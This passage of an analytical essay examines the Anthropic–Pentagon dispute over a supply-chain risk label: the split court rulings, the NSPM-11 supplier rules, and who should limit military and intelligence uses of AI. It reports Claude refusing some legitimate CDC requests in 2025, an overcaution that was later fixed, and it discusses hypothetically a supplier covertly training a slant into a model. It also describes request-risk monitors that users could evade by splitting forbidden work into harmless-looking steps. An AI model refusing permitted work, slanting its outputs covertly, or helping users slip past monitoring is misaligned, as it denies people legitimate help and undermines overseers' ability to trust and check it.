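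Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it the next day. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who had written the risk assessment behind the designation, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the department's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

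### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different statutes. The California court suspended the designation and the wider bans on 26 March. The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

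The final rulings also conflict:

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | One | Three, who split 2–1 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252, on sabotage of national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes |
| Main reasons | The government punished Anthropic for its speech, gave it no chance to respond first, and had no evidence that it would sabotage anything | Weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's job, and he stayed within the statute and the Constitution |
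| Consequence | Anthropic wins relief from the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems, including those its contractors supply |

The California case depended on whether the Pentagon had designated Anthropic to punish it for protected speech, according to Parloff's (2026) account of the July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. Judge Rita Lin found that it had. In his four-page risk assessment, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had also kept negotiating with Anthropic despite calling it a threat, and later discussed working with it on a new model, Mythos. Lin cited news reports that the NSA had begun using Mythos in April.

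She did not rule that the Pentagon had to accept Anthropic's terms. Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. According to an article in Lawfare, the government doesn't need extraordinary powers to stop using a vendor.

In Washington, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao formed the majority. They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to build Claude into its systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report on a little-known website. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that both judges had emphasised at a hearing in May that AI models are unpredictable, and that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had criticised Hegseth's decision at that hearing,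 dissented.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). There is no public sign that the court has decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a prediction.

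For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude, which affects the intelligence agencies inside the department, such as the NSA and DIA. The rulings' effect is less clear for the CIA, which is outside the department and isn't among the agencies Lin lists as having cut off Claude.

### The fear of a supplier's hidden hand

During the California case, the government changed its argument about the danger Anthropic posed. Michael first warned that the company might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not do this, and the government stopped relying on the claim. It then argued that the company could "preemptively and surreptitiously" train its own moral and policy views into a future version of Claude.

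This second fear is relevant to intelligence assessments. A supplier that disliked a policy could, in principle, train a model to make the evidence for that policy sound slightly weaker. The port analyst could not tell such an edit from an ordinary one. Post-training can also add a slant by accident.

But any supplier could secretly slant its model. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of Anthropic as its only reason for singling Claude out. A public quarrel with the Pentagon is weak evidence that a company would corrupt its product, and the absence of a quarrel doesn't rule it out. Replacing one supplier with another therefore does little to reduce the risk unless the agency can test for slant. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model on prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare the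 results with those of earlier models and with human answers. Neither has disclosed whether those tests would catch a model that strengthened one judgement in 20.

### What NSPM-11 demands of suppliers

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, came while both cases were pending. It sets three rules on agencies' dealings with suppliers.

First, agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company has the "capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that staff depend on. They must also ensure that no company can materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Because the rule covers capability, a supplier's promise never to use an off switch would not be enough. Claude already seems to have met this standard on Pentagon systems, according to the evidence in California.

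This rule could help with the port paragraph. If a supplier replaced the model behind an editing tool and the new one wrote "very unlikely" more often, the agency should have known about the replacement and approved it. But the memorandum doesn't define a material change, and an agency that had never measured how the old model handled probabilities couldn't tell whether the new one handled them differently.

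Second, officials must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. The text doesn't mention usage terms, but Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reads it as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That is probably the intention, given the timing. But it is uncertain whether a company has shown such a pattern if it declines to sell its product for one use and offers to help the agency move to a competitor.

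Third, agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year when national security requires them, for example to test a model or keep an urgent operation running. They must personally report each exception in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. This is one of the few places where NSPM-11 requires a named official to explain a particular AI decision to someone else, though both advisers work for the President. The memorandum doesn't specify whether an agency can renew an exception.

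### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The full contracts for classified work are not public, so outsiders cannot compare what the companies accepted. Hegseth's January order suggests that any contract signed since then allows "any lawful use", but a contract with that phrase might still add conditions elsewhere.

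OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a staff memo obtained by the press. He was writing about a competitor that had just taken his customer, and nobody can judge his remark without seeing the contract. If OpenAI could use the layer to block requests, the layer would be hard to reconcile with NSPM-11's later rule that no supplier may be able to prevent use.

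The CIA has responded by buying from several companies. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April that the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain its use of AI, as Defense One reported. He didn't name Anthropic. Having several suppliers makes it easier to drop one. But if their terms differ, an officer can take a task that one contract forbids to another company's model. The limit then does more to keep the supplier out of work it objects to than to protect the people the limit was meant for.

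### Who should draw the line?

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a President who misuses surveillance but not a company's chief executive. According to MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, wrote in April that the President and the Pentagon should control military operations, "not a tech company". The government also has a practical argument. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Amodei's side describes the negotiations differently, but no commander would want to depend on reaching a supplier by phone.

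The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said that it had no interest in either use Anthropic forbade: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). On this view, a contract term forbidding these uses would only give the company a right to interpret it.

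The word "lawful" is a difficulty because, in classified work, the executive's own lawyers usually decide what it covers, often in secret, and voters can't punish a decision they never hear about. Suppose an agency bought the phone location records of a million Americans and had a model summarize each person's week. The agency's lawyers might well conclude that each step was lawful, while Anthropic would call the result mass surveillance. Amodei made this argument to Michael, writing that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

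Anthropic defends its limits partly by citing its expertise. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that he wasn't second-guessing how the Pentagon runs operations. This argument is persuasive for weapons. A company that has tested its model and found it too unreliable to choose targets should be able to refuse to sell it for that purpose, much as an aircraft manufacturer can refuse to approve a dangerous load.

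The argument from technical expertise is less persuasive for surveillance. Anthropic did make a technical point when it warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But its larger objection was that such surveillance is wrong even if the model works perfectly, and its engineers have no special authority on that question. The company can still argue more simply that a business may decline to sell something, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon could fairly reply that moving takes months once a model is built into classified systems, so a supplier's refusal is more disruptive than an ordinary decision not to sell.

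Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official, argues that Congress should set the limits on use, rather than the supplier or the executive, starting with a ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. In Nguyen and Horowitz, he distinguishes control of a deployed system, which NSPM-11 gives to the government, from the power to set limits on its use, which NSPM-11 leaves open. A statute would bind every agency whichever company's model it used, and a new President or company chief executive couldn't drop it. Legislators would also have to defend it in public.

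A ban on "unlawful" surveillance would change little by itself, because unlawful surveillance is already forbidden. To settle the dispute, Congress would need to decide hard cases such as the bought location records. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz reports growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by rules that Congress sets.

Under a sensible division, Congress would decide questions about rights, and suppliers would document what their models can't do reliably. An agency head who wanted to use a model beyond its documented limits would have to sign for that decision. If a supplier's tests showed that a model often dropped caveats from intelligence reports, an agency could still use it for summaries, but a named official would have knowingly accepted the risk. This would keep most of the benefit of the supplier's expertise without giving the supplier a veto.

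### What a supplier can see on a classified network

Both sides argued as though a usage term would constrain the Pentagon. In practice, Anthropic had almost no means of knowing whether the Pentagon was keeping to it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated these facts about Pentagon systems as undisputed:

| Can Anthropic… | Answer |
|---|---|
| Read what users ask Claude? | No |
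| Read the risk scores that the government version records for each request? | No |
| Block a request? | No; the monitor only records scores |
| Change or shut down a model in use? | No |
| Replace a model? | Only with a new one that the Pentagon has tested and approved |
| Shape a model before delivery? | Yes, through training |

The two limits were therefore "purely contractual", in the court's words. If an officer had used Claude to compile files on a million Americans, the company would have found out only if someone had told it. Other suppliers might see more, especially if they run the cloud that hosts their models, but their arrangements aren't public.

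Training partly gets round this, because a model trained to refuse certain requests will refuse them on any network. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. As this example shows, refusals are a crude tool, because a model receives one request at a time and can't check whether the user has a legitimate reason for it. An officer with a forbidden purpose can also split the work into steps that look harmless. Undisclosed refusals would also confirm the government's fear that suppliers are building their own policies into its systems.

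Suppliers sometimes hear from partners about how their models are used. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with another software company, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei then assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael still counted the question as evidence of hostility in his risk assessment. Other companies may conclude that it is safer not to ask about how their models are used.

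People inside government are much better placed to check. The agency has the audit logs, and its inspector general can demand them. Claude's risk scores could make the search manageable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers made a million requests a year and the monitor gave one in 1,000 a high score. An inspector who spent five minutes on each high-scoring request would need about 83 hours, or two weeks' work. She would also have to look for patterns across requests, since surveillance done in small steps might never produce a high score. She could then tell the supplier whether the agency had kept to the contract, without revealing what anyone had asked.

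Congress could ask the suppliers directly, but this became harder on 20 November 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, an executive order requires federal contractors to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, and to withhold any communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged. A committee that wanted to know which limits an AI company had agreed to drop might therefore have to get the answer from the agency that had demanded that they be dropped.

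### What a ruling or a statute would settle

If the full D.C. Circuit reversed the September decision, the Pentagon would lose one way of punishing a supplier that refused its terms. It could still insist on "all lawful uses" and buy from someone else. If the decision stands, a company that refuses could lose subcontracting work as well as its own contracts. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that this would expose American companies to punishment for turning down Pentagon demands. The courts would still have to resolve their disagreement about the Constitution. A separate government appeal against the March injunction in California had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

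None of these outcomes would settle whether an agency may use a model to analyse Americans' data in bulk, because the judges were deciding how the government may treat a supplier. A statute could settle that for every supplier at once, but it would work only if Congress also required agencies to log the relevant uses and gave an inspector general the staff to read the logs. Otherwise, only the agency would know whether it was obeying the law, just as only the agency knew whether it was keeping to Anthropic's terms.

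The port assessment would be unaffected either way. Strengthening a judgement about a foreign port would be a lawful use under any version of the contract, and it involves neither surveillance of Americans nor autonomous warfare.
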